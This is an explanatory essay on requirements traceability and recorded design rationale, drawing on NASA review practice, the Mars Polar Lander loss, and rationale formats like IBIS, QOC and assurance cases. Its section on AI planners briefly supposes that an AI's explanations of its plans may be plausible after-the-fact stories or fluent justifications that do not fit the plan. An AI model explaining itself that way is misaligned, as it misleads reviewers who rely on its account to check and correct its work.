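# Requirements traceability and recorded design rationale: what a reviewer needs to check an engineer's design or an AI's plan

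## What makes a design reviewable?

Requirements traceability is the ability to follow a requirement back to its origin and forward to the design, code and tests that address it. Design rationale is the record of why designers made a decision, which options they rejected and what they assumed. Engineers record both for spacecraft, aircraft, bridges and other things too large for one person to keep in mind. The records are mostly for people who weren't involved in the original decisions, such as the technician who replaces a part ten years later, the team that reuses the design, and the reviewer who has to judge the design before anything is built.

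In a design review, people examine a design and decide whether it may go forward. SEBoK's *Technical Reviews and Audits*, part of an online reference work for systems engineers, adds that the parties agree on the criteria beforehand and measure progress against the project's technical requirements.

### Who reviews, and what they have to go on

The glossary of NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* defines a preliminary design review as one that must show that a design meets all its requirements at acceptable risk and within cost and schedule limits, so that detailed design can begin. The later critical design review determines whether the design is mature enough to start full-scale fabrication.

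For major projects, NASA adds an independent review by a Standing Review Board, whose members did not produce the design and do not answer to those who did. Under NASA's *Standing Review Board Handbook* (2023), members must come from outside the project's management chain and either be free of conflicts of interest or have an approved plan for managing them. The chair may not come from the centre that is building the system. The board only advises, and a senior manager, the "decision authority", approves or refuses the move to the next phase. The chair must send a one-page summary of preliminary findings within 24 to 48 hours of the review's end.

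Such a board will almost always know less than the designers, because its members must be independent of the daily work and it is normally inactive between reviews. Members get access to the project's existing cost, schedule and risk data 100 days before the review, and receive formal deliveries 60 and 20 days before it. At the review, the project's leaders brief the board on each topic in turn and answer questions as they go.

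The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (2025) is an audit of how well this works. Boards typically have 12 to 16 participants, and the civil servants among them serve in addition to doing their regular jobs. In the audit's survey, 59 of 125 respondents said that missing or late information had hurt the quality of a review, and 31 of 112 said their regular duties left them too little time for review work. Most respondents (137 of 159) thought the official timelines were sufficient, so late delivery seems to be a bigger problem than the timelines themselves. The survey recorded participants' opinions and did not measure how many design flaws the boards missed.

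More contact between the board and the project could remedy this, and 114 of 134 respondents wanted extra meetings between reviews. Some others worried that too much interaction would compromise the members' independence. That worry has some basis, since the Inspector General also found that 5 of 23 board chairs had felt pressure to change scores or recommendations. Part of the reviewer's ignorance therefore results from staying independent, and a good written record is one of the few ways to reduce it without giving up that independence.

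### Requirements, verification and validation

A requirement states what a system must do or a limit it must respect, in terms that someone can check. NASA writes requirements as sentences with "shall". NASA's *Technical Requirements Definition* gives the example of a thrust vector controller, the mechanism that swivels a rocket engine to steer the vehicle. The initial statement, that the controller shall provide control about the pitch and yaw axes, is too vague to test. The engineers replace it with numbers: the controller shall swivel the engine by at most 9 degrees (±0.1), at no more than 5 degrees per second (±0.3), and provide a force of 40,000 pounds (±500). NASA's checklist for requirement writers also warns against words such as "adequate", "robust" and "user-friendly" because they are too vague to test.

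A design element is anything the designers chose in order to meet a requirement. It can be a physical part, a material, a software module or an operating procedure.

Verification checks whether the team built the product to its requirements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation checks whether a product that meets those requirements will do what its users need. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a symposium presentation, apply both terms to requirements as well as to the finished product. One can verify that a requirement is correct and complete, and validate that it represents the customer's need. The difference between verification and validation matters to a reviewer because they need different information. If an engine is required to swivel 9 degrees and does, it passes verification even if the vehicle turns out to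 need 11. A reviewer can't catch that error from the requirement and the test result alone, and also needs to know where the 9-degree figure came from.

### Four questions about one part

NASA's definition of the preliminary design review contains a fairly complete list of what a reviewer wants to know. The team has to show that the design meets its requirements and that they have selected the correct option, identified the interfaces, and described their verification methods. These four points also apply to a single part, and engineers keep a different kind of record for each. ECSS's *System engineering general requirements* (2017), a common standard for European space projects, has a separate document for each point.

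| The reviewer's question | What answers it | ECSS document |
|---|---|---|
| What is this part for? | Trace links: recorded connections between the part and the requirements it serves | Requirements traceability matrix |
| Why this solution? | Design rationale | Design justification file |
| What does it assume? | An agreed description of what passes between two parts, with units, formats, timing and limits | Interface control document |
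| How do we know it works? | Verification evidence, such as calculations and test results | Verification control document |

A bridge bearing shows how the questions differ. It sits between the deck and its support, carries the deck's weight down, and lets the deck shift and rotate. Bearings are a small part of a bridge's cost, but the National Academies warn of significant problems when bearings function badly. According to Britain's Steel Construction Institute (SCI), a bridge usually has a fixed bearing at one support and movement bearings at the others, and most of the movement comes from the deck expanding and contracting with temperature.

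Suppose a reviewer receives a drawing of a straight steel deck, 60 metres long, with a bearing at one end that can slide 25 millimetres either way. The drawing has enough detail to build from, but the reviewer can't use it to answer any of the four questions.

A trace link would connect the bearing to a requirement, for example that the deck shall expand and contract over its full temperature range without pushing its supports sideways. Without the link, someone trying to cut costs might think the sliding surface is optional. The requirement also has to come before the choice of part. The Federal Highway Administration's *Bearing Design Example* begins with criteria for movement, rotation and load before selecting a type of bearing. The rationale would explain the choice of bearing type. For example, the designers may have considered a rubber pad that deforms sideways and rejected it because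 it would have had to be too thick.

The verification evidence here is a calculation. The Federal Highway Administration's movement criterion needs a number, and for steel bridges AISC (1997), the American steel construction institute, gives the formula

Δ = α L ΔT

where Δ is the movement, α the coefficient of thermal expansion, L the length that expands, and ΔT the change from the bridge's average temperature at installation. Steel expands by about 12 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so this deck moves 0.72 millimetres per degree. If its temperature ranges from −15°C to 35°C, and the crew centres the bearing when the deck is at 10°C, the deck moves 18 millimetres each way. The bearing allows 25. A reviewer can redo this sum in a minute.

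The assumption is in the last few words of the definition of ΔT. If the crew centres the bearing on a winter morning with the deck at −5°C, the deck will warm by 40 degrees before the end of a hot summer and move 29 millimetres, more than the bearing can take. This can happen even though the arithmetic was right and nobody has changed the design. An interface control document for the bearing and the deck would list the setting temperature with the loads and dimensions, so both the reviewer and the crew could check it.

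The questions and records don't match as neatly as they appear to in the table. The formula also assumes a straight bridge, and AISC cautions that skewed and curved bridges can move in more complex ways. That assumption belongs with the design rationale because no neighbouring part depends on it. The records don't need separate files. SEBoK's *System Requirements Definition* recommends attaching to each requirement its rationale, the trace to its source, the criteria for successful verification and the name of an owner, whom the reviewer can contact with questions.

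British road authorities review designs in stages. Essex Highways' *Technical Approval of Third Party Structures Guidance for Applicants* first requires acceptance of an "Approval in Principle" or "Design Rationale" document, which settles the form of the structure, the traffic loads, the technical standards and the category of check the design will receive. This lets reviewers challenge the type of structure before anyone has spent months on calculations. Under the procedure in Standards for Highways (2002), an approval authority reviews the proposals, a checker carries out an independent check, and both the designer and the checker sign certificates.

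### Reviewable by whom, and by when

A design or plan is reviewable if a competent outsider can tell, in the time available, whether it meets its requirements and why it should work. Reviewability therefore always depends on the reviewer and the deadline. A bridge engineer could check the bearing's records in an hour, but a planning officer might not manage it in a week unless the designers also explained the formula and where the temperature range came from.

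Because a reviewer's time is fixed, more documentation can make a design less reviewable. Reviewability also indicates little about quality. Excellent records let a reviewer quickly find that a design is poor, while a sound design with no records may be impossible to approve responsibly. Records also need to include the conditions their claims depend on. "Maximum movement 18 millimetres" is true of the bearing if the crew sets it at 10°C, but a reviewer who isn't told that temperature can't use the figure.

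Without a record of the designers' reasons, a reviewer has to reconstruct them from the design by recalculating the loads and guessing which alternatives the designers considered. That amounts to designing the thing a second time. A reviewer could do this for one bearing, but not for a spacecraft in the 20 days after the final data delivery. Some reasons can't be reconstructed at all, because they came from a conversation or a constraint that has since gone. NASA tells its engineers to write down the reason for a requirement along with the requirement, since the reason "may be lost if not recorded".

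### Missing, hidden and wrong records

The record a reviewer needs may never have been written, may be impossible to find, or may be false. The Inspector General's audit contains examples of all three problems. They concern the paperwork of reviewing and managing projects more than the designs themselves, but design records can have the same problems.

A record that a reviewer needs may be missing, hidden or wrong. Of 30 programmes and projects in the sample, 11 had no signed terms of reference before their first review, so the board did not have that record when it needed it. When the auditors asked for proof that board members had been screened for conflicts of interest, many officials could not produce it, though some of the files turned up in the legal offices that had done the screening. Those records existed but were hidden from the people who had to rely on them, much as an assumption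 behind the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 was buried in the project's documentation. An electric aircraft project had a risk management plan, but according to a request filed at a review, the plan was out of date and its references needed correcting.

It is hard for an outside reviewer to tell whether a record is missing or hidden. In 53 of 72 reviews, the auditors could not judge whether the project had delivered its data on time because they received too little documentation or none, and they could not tell whether more existed. In both cases the reviewer at least knows that something is lacking and can ask for it. But a wrong record still fills its place in the checklist, so the reviewer discovers the error only by comparing the record with the thing it describes or by working out the answer independently.

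The remedies also conflict. Writing more fills gaps, but it gives the reviewer more to search and the engineers more to keep up to date, so adding missing records can easily make others hard to find or wrong.

### When the proposer is an AI system

An AI planner is an AI system that proposes a plan or design for someone else to approve. The person approving it is in much the same position as one of NASA's boards, but has less time to prepare. A human team takes months or years over a design, and during that time board members can sit in on reviews of its subsystems and question engineers who remember their reasons. An AI planner may deliver in minutes a plan that a reviewer would need weeks to work out unaided, so the reviewer can't get to know the plan gradually unless someone sets aside time for it. The reviewer can question the system afterwards, but its answer may be a plausible explanation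 composed on the spot, which may not reflect what actually produced the choice.

So the reviewer depends heavily on the review package, meaning everything that arrives with the plan. What an AI planner should have to include in it is a large, separate question. The four questions are the same whether a person or an AI produced the design, but the balance among the three failures may well shift. Human engineers leave records out partly because writing them takes time, while an AI system can quickly write pages of reasons for every step. Missing records could then become rare, and most of the reviewer's trouble could come from important assumptions that are hard to find in hundreds of pages, or from fluent justifications that do not fit the plan.

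## How does requirements traceability work, and what does it let a reviewer check?

Trace links record what each part of a design is for. Each link has a direction, so engineers can treat the set as a directed graph, a collection of points joined by arrows. The arrows run from a source, such as a customer interview or a regulation, to a requirement, then to the design elements that meet it, the code that implements them and the tests that check the result. Tests usually have a link straight from the requirement as well, because a test written from the code alone would not show whether the code meets the requirement.

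In forward tracing, a reviewer starts at a requirement and follows its links to the design, code and tests that deal with it. If the links stop early, somebody forgot the requirement or hasn't got to it yet. In backward tracing, the reviewer starts at a piece of code or a part and asks which requirement it serves. If there is none, the piece may be unnecessary or do something nobody asked for. *SWE-052*, the page on traceability in NASA's software handbook, calls such pieces "orphan" elements. It tells the project team to discuss whether each one is necessary and, if so, to add the missing requirement.

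A requirement may need several design elements, each of which may also serve other requirements. An engineer who deletes the requirement therefore can't assume that those elements can be deleted too.

A traceability matrix is the same graph written as a table, with requirements along one side and the things that should meet them along the other. Most reviewers see trace links in this form.

### An infusion pump

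Take an invented infusion pump, a machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a steady rate. It has four requirements:

- R1: The pump shall deliver fluid within 5% of the set rate.
- R2: The pump shall sound an alarm within 2 seconds of the line pressure passing a set limit, which usually means a blocked line.
- R3: The pump shall not deliver more than a set maximum dose in any hour.
- R4: The pump shall run for 4 hours on its battery if mains power fails.

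The designers have chosen six elements and recorded these links:

| Design element | R1 (rate) | R2 (alarm) | R3 (dose limit) | R4 (battery) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1: motor and speed controller | link | | | |
| D2: flow sensor | link | | link | |
| D3: pressure sensor | | link | | |
| D4: alarm software and buzzer | | link | | |
| D5: dose counter, which stops the motor at the limit | | | link | |
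| D6: watchdog timer, which restarts the pump's computer if it freezes | | | | |

Two fractions summarise the table:

forward coverage = requirements with at least one design element ÷ all requirements = 3/4

backward coverage = design elements with at least one requirement ÷ all design elements = 5/6

The column for R4 is empty because nobody has designed a battery. A reviewer can see that in seconds without knowing anything about pumps. The row for the watchdog timer is also empty, because no requirement calls for one.

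Suppose the alarm takes 5 seconds to sound because the software averages the pressure over that time, so that a patient rolling over doesn't set it off. R2's two links, to the pressure sensor and the alarm software, are still correct, because a link only records which parts are meant to meet a requirement. Engineers still have to verify that those parts meet it. Adding tests to the matrix helps only if the test for R2 times the alarm. A test that raises the pressure and checks that the buzzer eventually sounds would also fill the cell, so the reviewer has to read the test itself.

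Other faults are even harder to see from the table. Air bubbles in the line can harm a patient, but the pump has no requirement about them, so no empty column shows the omission. An engineer in a hurry could link R4 to the motor, on the grounds that the motor uses the battery's power, and forward coverage would rise to 4/4 even though the pump still had no battery. The table also has no place for faults that lie between two elements. The dose counter is correctly linked and works well by itself, but if the watchdog restarts the computer and the restart erases the count, the patient could receive a second full dose within the same hour.

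Low coverage gives a reviewer more information than high coverage does, because a gap needs an explanation, while a full table only shows that somebody put something in every row and column.

### Following a change

Links are also useful after the first review, when someone wants to change the design. Engineers use them to find what else the change might affect, which is called impact analysis. *Requirements traceability state-of-the-art*, a review by Torkar, Gorschek and colleagues of research from 1997 to 2007, lists impact analysis among the main uses of traceability, along with finding the source of a requirement and measuring a project's progress.

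Suppose a hospital wants the pump's dose limit to apply over 24 hours instead of one hour. The engineers follow the links forward from R3 to the flow sensor and the dose counter, and then to their code and tests. They may find that the sensor's small errors add up to too much over 24 hours, and decide to replace it. They then trace backward from the sensor and find that it also serves R1, so they have to repeat the delivery rate test even though nobody had planned to change the delivery rate.

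This gives the engineers a list of things to check, but they must still judge which ones the change affects. The list is also only as complete and accurate as the links. No link connects the watchdog timer to the dose counter, so an engineer who changes the counter isn't prompted to consider restarts, even though erasing a day's count would be worse than erasing an hour's.

### Requirements that the designers add

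The watchdog timer is probably a good idea, since computers do freeze, but it lacks a requirement, for example that the pump shall restart its computer within one second of a freeze. This would be a derived requirement, which designers add themselves and which doesn't follow directly from a higher-level requirement. According to guidance from Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA), such requirements result from design decisions. Its examples include timing criteria and partitioning, which keeps programs on a shared computer from interfering with each other.

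In civil aviation, the software standard DO-178C has strict rules about derived requirements. It is the latest edition of the standard that most makers of airliner software have followed to get approval from regulators. It dates from December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013, according to Holloway (2015), in *Explicate '78*. Developers must record links from the system's requirements to high-level software requirements, and from those to tests and to low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from. DO-178C allows derived requirements, which have no parent in this chain, but developers must explain why each one exists and pass it to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety.

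The reason is that the safety assessment comes before the standard is applied, as Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* points out. The assessment determines how serious the consequences of a software failure would be, and so which of five levels of rigour the developers must apply. The assessors judged the system as it stood at that time, and a derived requirement may add behaviour they have never considered. For example, a programmer sees restarting a frozen computer as a repair, but a safety assessor who heard about the pump's watchdog would want to know what the restart erases, and might ask for a dose count that survives it.

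Sending derived requirements back in this way lets the safety assessment account for requirements added later, but it doesn't make the original requirements correct. In a 2018 analysis for the FAA, the American aviation regulator, Holloway and Graydon observed that DO-178C places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements.

NASA has its own rule, which NASA (2022) made mandatory for its employees until March 2027. Project managers must "perform, record, and maintain" traceability in both directions, and how much depends on the class of software. Classes A to C, which run from crewed spacecraft to mission support, need six kinds of link:

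- from higher-level requirements to software requirements
- from software requirements to system hazards
- from software requirements to design components
- from design components to code
- from software requirements to verifications
- from software requirements to non-conformances, which are recorded failures to meet a requirement

For class D software (basic research and engineering), only the links to hazards, verifications and non-conformances are required. Class F software (general office and business) requires the links to higher-level requirements, verifications and non-conformances.

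The links to hazards and non-conformances are fairly recent additions to the rule. The hazard links let a reviewer who is short of time start from the hazards. On the pump, the reviewer would start from an overdose and check everything that is supposed to prevent one.

NASA also wants a justification for any requirement without a parent. For instance, if designers split the software into several programs, they need requirements for how those programs exchange data, and they can trace those requirements to the decision to split the software. The handbook suggests putting each requirement's text in the matrix along with its number. It also recommends making a named team member responsible for the matrix, because keeping the links up to date takes a lot of work.

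### Before and after the specification

A reviewer may need to know where the pump's 2 seconds came from, as with the rocket engine's 9 degrees. The links from the requirement to the design can't show that, because the source of the figure came before the requirement.

Gotel and Finkelstein (1994), in *An analysis of the requirements traceability problem*, distinguished two directions of tracing. Tracing after the specification connects a written requirement to the design, code and tests that follow from it. Tracing before the specification connects the requirement to its origins, such as the people who asked for it, business rules or earlier documents. In empirical studies involving over 100 practitioners, they found that inadequate tracing before the specification caused most of the problems attributed to poor traceability.

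Once a specification exists, designers and testers can refer to each requirement by its number and fixed wording. Before that, the requirements are scattered across interviews, meeting notes, an older product and people's memories. Several of these sources may contribute to one sentence in the specification, which doesn't record where the sentence came from. The pump's 2-second figure might have come from a clinical study, a nurse's guess or the previous model. Tracing a requirement back to its sources is so different from tracing it forward into design and testing that Gotel and Finkelstein thought it unlikely that any single solution would cover both.

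Their finding is about where practitioners' difficulties came from, not how many faulty products resulted, and it is more than thirty years old. But researchers don't seem to have followed the advice very far. Mucha, Kaufmann and Riehle (2024), in *A systematic literature review of pre-requirements specification traceability*, examined 77 articles published between 1992 and 2022 and concluded that tracing to origins had still received much less research than tracing to code and other later products. One likely reason is that a program (including an AI system) can search code, tests and design documents for missing links, but nobody can search a conversation that left no notes.

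### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander reached Mars on 3 December 1999, turned to enter the atmosphere and never made contact again. The fullest account is *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which managed the mission with Lockheed Martin as prime contractor. The board concluded that the lander had probably switched off its engines too early. It also found that a sentence meant to prevent this was in one requirements document but missing from the next.

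The lander was to come down on a parachute and then on its engines. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown so that the lander wouldn't tip over. The legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the movement tended to produce a brief false touchdown signal, which in tests lasted on average between 5 and 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row as a touchdown, so a false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always count as a touchdown, and one between 10 and 20 might, depending on timing.

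The system requirements included a safeguard against this. According to JPL, the first of three requirements on touchdown sensing required the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, which kept the processor load constant. It also barred the software from using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a height that engineers later changed to 40 metres. When engineers wrote the more detailed software requirements, they carried over everything in the three requirements except that restriction.

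The finished software could not cut the engines until the lander was down to 40 metres, but it stored any touchdown signal that arrived earlier and never cleared it. At 40 metres, it checked for sensors that were stuck on. The false signal had ended long before, so the sensor passed the check, and the stored signal was then enough to shut down the engines. The lander would have fallen the rest of the way and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles per hour. One extra line of code that resets the stored value prevents this, and the team working on the next lander, planned for 2001, added it.

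A traceability matrix might have exposed the omission, but only if it was detailed enough. A matrix with one row for each of the three system requirements would have shown full coverage, because each requirement had a link to the software requirements. But the three requirements contain seven "shall" statements, and by JPL's comparison of the two documents, only six reached the software requirements. A matrix with a row for each statement would have had one empty row.

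Filling that row might not have saved the lander. A programmer could take "use" to mean "act on", and the software already refrained from acting on the readings until 40 metres. The requirement gave a height but did not mention the false signals it was meant to guard against. JPL finds only that this omission "may have" led the programmers to overlook the need for a reset. The effect on testing is clearer. Testers checked the software against its written requirements, so no one tested this requirement, either on the individual piece of software or on the whole system.

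JPL and Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, a comparison of five such losses, both describe the sensors' behaviour as "understood". Yet JPL also found that the software designers and systems engineers didn't know about it. Both can be true if only the people who worked on the legs knew. A test on 16 June 1997 had shown the false signal, but nobody recognised its importance. Two weeks later engineers reviewed the touchdown code together, but the engineer responsible for the sensors wasn't there. Nobody changed the requirements after the leg tests.

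The team had another chance on 4 June 1998, when it unfolded the legs on the spacecraft itself with the touchdown software running. An error in a wiring drawing had left the sensors miswired, so their signals couldn't get through. When technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, the software registered nothing. They corrected the wiring and pushed again, and the software registered the push. But they didn't unfold the legs again, which was the part of the test that could have revealed the fault. A matrix with a link to this test would have looked complete, although the test provided no evidence about false signals.

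A final review nearly caught the fault. After NASA lost another spacecraft, Mars Climate Orbiter, in September 1999, more than 50 senior JPL specialists drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the ways the landing could fail, which included a premature touchdown signal. According to JPL, they had no concerns about it after Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing. The reviewers had identified the right danger, but the description they relied on didn't match what the software did. The fault came to light only when an engineer testing the 2001 lander pressed a touchdown button too early, released it, and was surprised to see the engines shut down anyway.

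The same inquiry found a fault that trace links would not have revealed. The lander was supposed to switch to its backup receiving equipment if no command arrived from Earth for a set time. After landing, though, the software wouldn't start timing until it had received a first command. If the main receiver had failed during the descent, that command would never have arrived and this software would never have made the switch, although a separate timed sequence would have done so in some cases. JPL had no complaint about the requirements for this function, which were much like those of earlier missions. The mistake was in the logic, and several rounds of review and testing missed it.

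No flight data confirm that the false signal destroyed the lander. The project had decided not to have the lander transmit during its descent, to save money, so there is no record of when the engines stopped. JPL's board judged that there was "little doubt" about the probable cause but could not rule out others. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) adds that nobody can know whether the lander reached the engine-powered part of the descent. If it did, the team considered premature shutdown "almost certain".

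The best evidence for that judgement comes from two tests in which engineers unfolded all three legs of the 2001 lander under Mars-like conditions. One leg produced a false signal long enough to have cut the engines in the first test, and two legs did in the second. These results make the explanation very plausible, but the lost lander could have failed in some other way before the software error could take effect.

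## How are the reasons for a design recorded?

The requirement that never reached Mars Polar Lander's software gave a height but no reason for it. Trace links can't supply a missing reason, so designers have to write down their reasons too. Since about 1970, people have invented several forms for doing this, and each makes some mistakes easy for a reviewer to find but leaves others hard to find.

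### Issues, positions and arguments

Horst Rittel, who taught design and architecture, thought of design as a kind of argument. In *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed the issue-based information system (IBIS), a method for writing the argument down. They intended it for political planning, according to their summary on the CogNexus website, but designers took it up too.

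In IBIS, an issue is a question that people debate, a position is a proposed answer, and an argument supports or opposes a position. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) explains that arguments can also oppose other arguments and that debating one issue usually raises new ones. The group resolves an issue by deciding which positions to accept.

A hypothetical pumping station keeps rainwater out of a road underpass and must remove 100 litres per second in the worst storm its designers planned for. The issue is whether to install one large pump or two small ones. Someone takes the position that there should be two, and argues that if one broke down, the other could still keep the road open in an ordinary storm. Someone else objects that two pumps need more maintenance. A reviewer can check whether anyone answered the objection and add any argument the team missed.

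But two small pumps are a good idea only if one of them can cope with an ordinary storm, which depends on how much water such a storm brings. If everyone on the team accepts a figure of 40 litres per second, nobody debates it, so it never becomes an issue and isn't recorded. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, criticise IBIS for leaving out such undebated assumptions. They also object that it can't show when the answer to one issue depends on the answer to another.

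One of them, Raymond McCall, had developed a variant to fix both problems. In his Procedural Hierarchy of Issues, every design question counts as an issue, whether or not anyone debates it, and issue A "serves" issue B if the answer to A influences the answer to B. The question about storm water would then serve the question about pumps. A reviewer who doubted the 40 litres could follow these links to every decision that depends on it.

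### One large pump or two small ones

Questions, Options and Criteria (QOC) is better suited to comparing alternatives. Allan MacLean and three colleagues published the notation in 1991 to make a design's trade-offs easier to discuss, according to AcaWiki's *Questions, Options, and Criteria*, a summary of their paper. Designers write down a question, options for answering it, and the criteria for choosing among them, then mark whether each option does well or badly on each criterion. They usually draw this as a diagram, but a table can hold the same information.

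Question: how should the station provide 100 litres per second?

| Criterion | Option 1: one 100-litre pump | Option 2: two 50-litre pumps |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 100 litres per second when everything works | good | good |
| Keeps the road open in an ordinary storm if a pump fails | bad | good |
| Costs little to buy | good | bad |
| Needs little maintenance | good | bad |

The single pump wins by three marks to two. If the team chose two pumps anyway, it must have cared more about breakdowns than about money, and a reviewer can ask whether the people paying for the station agree.

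A reviewer can also look for missing options. According to the University of Cape Town's *MSc-IT Study Material*, someone who later thinks of a better solution can tell from such a record whether the designers rejected it or never considered it. The designers here did not list the option of two 100-litre pumps, one of them a spare, which could handle even the worst storm if one pump broke down.

The assumption to attack in this table is behind the "good" for two pumps when one fails. The mark only makes sense if the second pump usually works when the first doesn't. Suppose any pump fails to start in 5% of storms. If the failures are independent, both small pumps fail in 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of storms. But they may share a power supply, or an inlet screen that clogs with leaves. If p is the chance that a pump fails and β is the share of failures that have a common cause and so stop both pumps,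 then

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β at 10%, both pumps fail in 0.70% of storms, nearly three times the first estimate. With β at 50%, they both fail in 2.6%. That is still better than the single pump's 5%, but the improvement may not be worth the price of the second pump.

Software developers today are more likely to write an architecture decision record, a short text file about one important decision. Michael Nygard coined the term in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011), although he didn't invent the decision log, according to the later guide *Architecture Decision Record*. *Architectural Decisions* (2020), a short history of the field, reports that the practice became mainstream in industry after 2010. Van Heesch, Avgeriou and Hilliard note that the idea also entered ISO/IEC/IEEE 42010, the international standard for describing architectures, in 2011.

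Nygard was thinking of people who join a project late. If they come across a puzzling decision and can't find out the reason, they have to either accept it blindly or change it blindly. His format has five parts and should take up no more than two pages. For the pumping station, it might look like this:

- Title: Decision 7: Two 50-litre pumps for the underpass
- Status: Accepted
- Context: The station must remove 100 litres per second in the worst storm. Ordinary storms bring at most 40 litres per second. Ambulances use the underpass, so closing it is costly. The budget is tight.
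- Decision: We will install two pumps that each remove 50 litres per second.
- Consequences: If one pump fails, the road stays open in ordinary storms but floods in the worst ones. The crew has two pumps to maintain. Both pumps take their power from the same cabinet, so one fault there would stop both.

A writer who follows the instruction to list all the consequences, including the bad ones, is likely to mention the shared power supply, which the QOC table left out. But the format has no separate place for rejected options, so this record omits the single large pump, and a reviewer can't tell why the team decided against it.

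The assumption to question now is that ordinary storms bring 40 litres of water per second. Suppose a car park has been built uphill since the team took its measurements, and ordinary storms now bring 55. With one pump out of service, the other falls behind by 5 litres per second, or 18 cubic metres an hour, and the underpass fills. The QOC table relied on the 40-litre figure without stating it. The decision record states the figure, but it looks like a fact because Nygard tells writers to describe the context in neutral language and the record has no heading for assumptions. A careful writer would add the figure's source and date.

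The error could also spread. According to Cognitect's article, the consequences of one decision are likely to become the context of later ones, so the engineer who plans the emergency generator may assume that one 50-litre pump is enough.

### Reasons attached to requirements

The requirements behind a design decision need recorded reasons too. NASA wants the rationale for each requirement to state why it exists, what was assumed in writing it, how it relates to the way people will operate the product, and which constraints earlier design decisions imposed. A typical assumption is that a programme to develop a new technology will succeed.

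If a requirement prescribes a particular method, NASA also wants the reason for allowing only that method. For example, the rationale for "The station shall have two pumps" would have to mention keeping the road open, and a reviewer could then point out that one pump and a large storage tank might also keep it open.

Intent specifications extend this to the whole design. Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher who compared the five spacecraft losses, describes them in *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* (2012). They contain the same information as an ordinary detailed specification, but she arranges it in seven levels:

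- Level 0: management plans and the state of the project
- Level 1: goals, requirements, constraints, hazards and known limitations
- Level 2: the principles on which the design relies
- Level 3: the division of the work among components
- Level 4: the design of each component
- Level 5: the code and hardware
- Level 6: manuals, audits and error reports from operation

Links connect each level with the ones above and below, so a reviewer can trace a piece of the design upward to find out why it is there. The assumptions appear beside the requirements they support.

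Her main example is TCAS II, a device on most airliners that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. One requirement is that it work for aircraft approaching each other horizontally at up to 1,200 knots. The assumption written directly below this requirement is that commercial aircraft fly at up to 600 knots, so two meeting head-on close at up to twice that speed. If someone introduced an airliner that flew at 700 knots, a reviewer would know at once that 1,200 was too low.

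A link also connects this requirement to the design principle that governs how early the device gives a warning. TCAS estimates the seconds left before two aircraft are closest with the formula

tau = 3600 × distance in nautical miles ÷ closing speed in knots

Two aircraft 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,200 knots have 30 seconds before they meet. Two of the faster airliners would have less than 26 seconds. An earlier warning would give pilots more time but also cause more unnecessary alerts. The specification records this trade-off and links it to the requirements on both sides.

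Another TCAS requirement is that the device must handle a traffic density of 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. The designers assumed that traffic might reach this level by 1990 and would not exceed it for the next 20 years. That period is over, so a reviewer today can tell that the figure needs rechecking. Leveson warns that without a record of such assumptions, numbers become "gospel" and everyone is afraid to change them.

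If a requirement is vague, a reviewer can follow all its links and still not know whether the design meets it. For example, a TCAS safety constraint requires that reversals of an instruction to the pilot, such as from "climb" to "descend", be "extremely rare". The constraint is linked to the hazard it addresses and to several design principles, but Leveson calls it vague and untestable. She couldn't find a definition of "extremely rare" in any of the TCAS documentation she had.

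### Assurance cases

The forms of record described so far mostly explain why designers chose one option over another. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A reviewer may need both kinds of record, because the best available option may still be too dangerous, and an acceptable design doesn't have to be the best one.

An assurance case starts with a claim, for example that the underpass is safe for traffic in any storm up to the worst one planned for. The authors divide this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. Here the smaller claims might be that the pumps together remove 100 litres per second, that 50 litres per second is enough in an ordinary storm, and that warning lights stop the traffic before the water gets too deep. The evidence could be a flow test, rainfall records and a trial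 of the lights. In the argument, the authors explain why the evidence supports each claim and why the smaller claims together establish the larger one. They also state their assumptions, such as that drivers obey the lights.

This gives a reviewer several separate things to challenge:

- Is the evidence accurate? The flow meter may have been faulty.
- Does it support the claim? A flow test with clean water says little about water full of leaves.
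- Do the smaller claims add up to the larger one? These don't cover a power cut that stops both the pumps and the lights.
- Are the assumptions true? Drivers may ignore the lights.

The third challenge is the hardest with the other forms of record. A traceability matrix would record which elements serve the safety requirement, but not why they are enough together. DO-178C, the software standard for airliners, also relies on an argument of this kind but doesn't write it out, and Holloway's *Explicate '78* tries to reconstruct it.

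The authors know from the start which conclusion they need, so they may collect only evidence that supports it. A reviewer therefore has to look for contrary evidence independently, as well as check the evidence in the case.

### Documents tidier than the work

All these records make design look orderly, as if engineers start with a requirement, consider some options and choose one for good reasons. In *A Rational Design Process* (1986), the software researchers Parnas and Clements argued that no software had ever been designed this way and that probably none ever would be. Customers don't know exactly what they want. Designers discover important facts only after they have started building, then have to backtrack while trying to save as much of their work as they can. They reuse old software because it is cheap, or try out a favourite idea that has little to do with the requirements.

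Nevertheless, they recommended writing the documents that an orderly process would have produced, which they called "faking" the process. The team tries to write them in the ideal order, starting with the requirements. Where it doesn't know something yet, it marks the gap and continues with a design that it expects to change. When it finds an error, it corrects the document and every later one that the correction affects. Leveson also allows engineers to work on all the levels of an intent specification at once, as long as they complete every level by the end.

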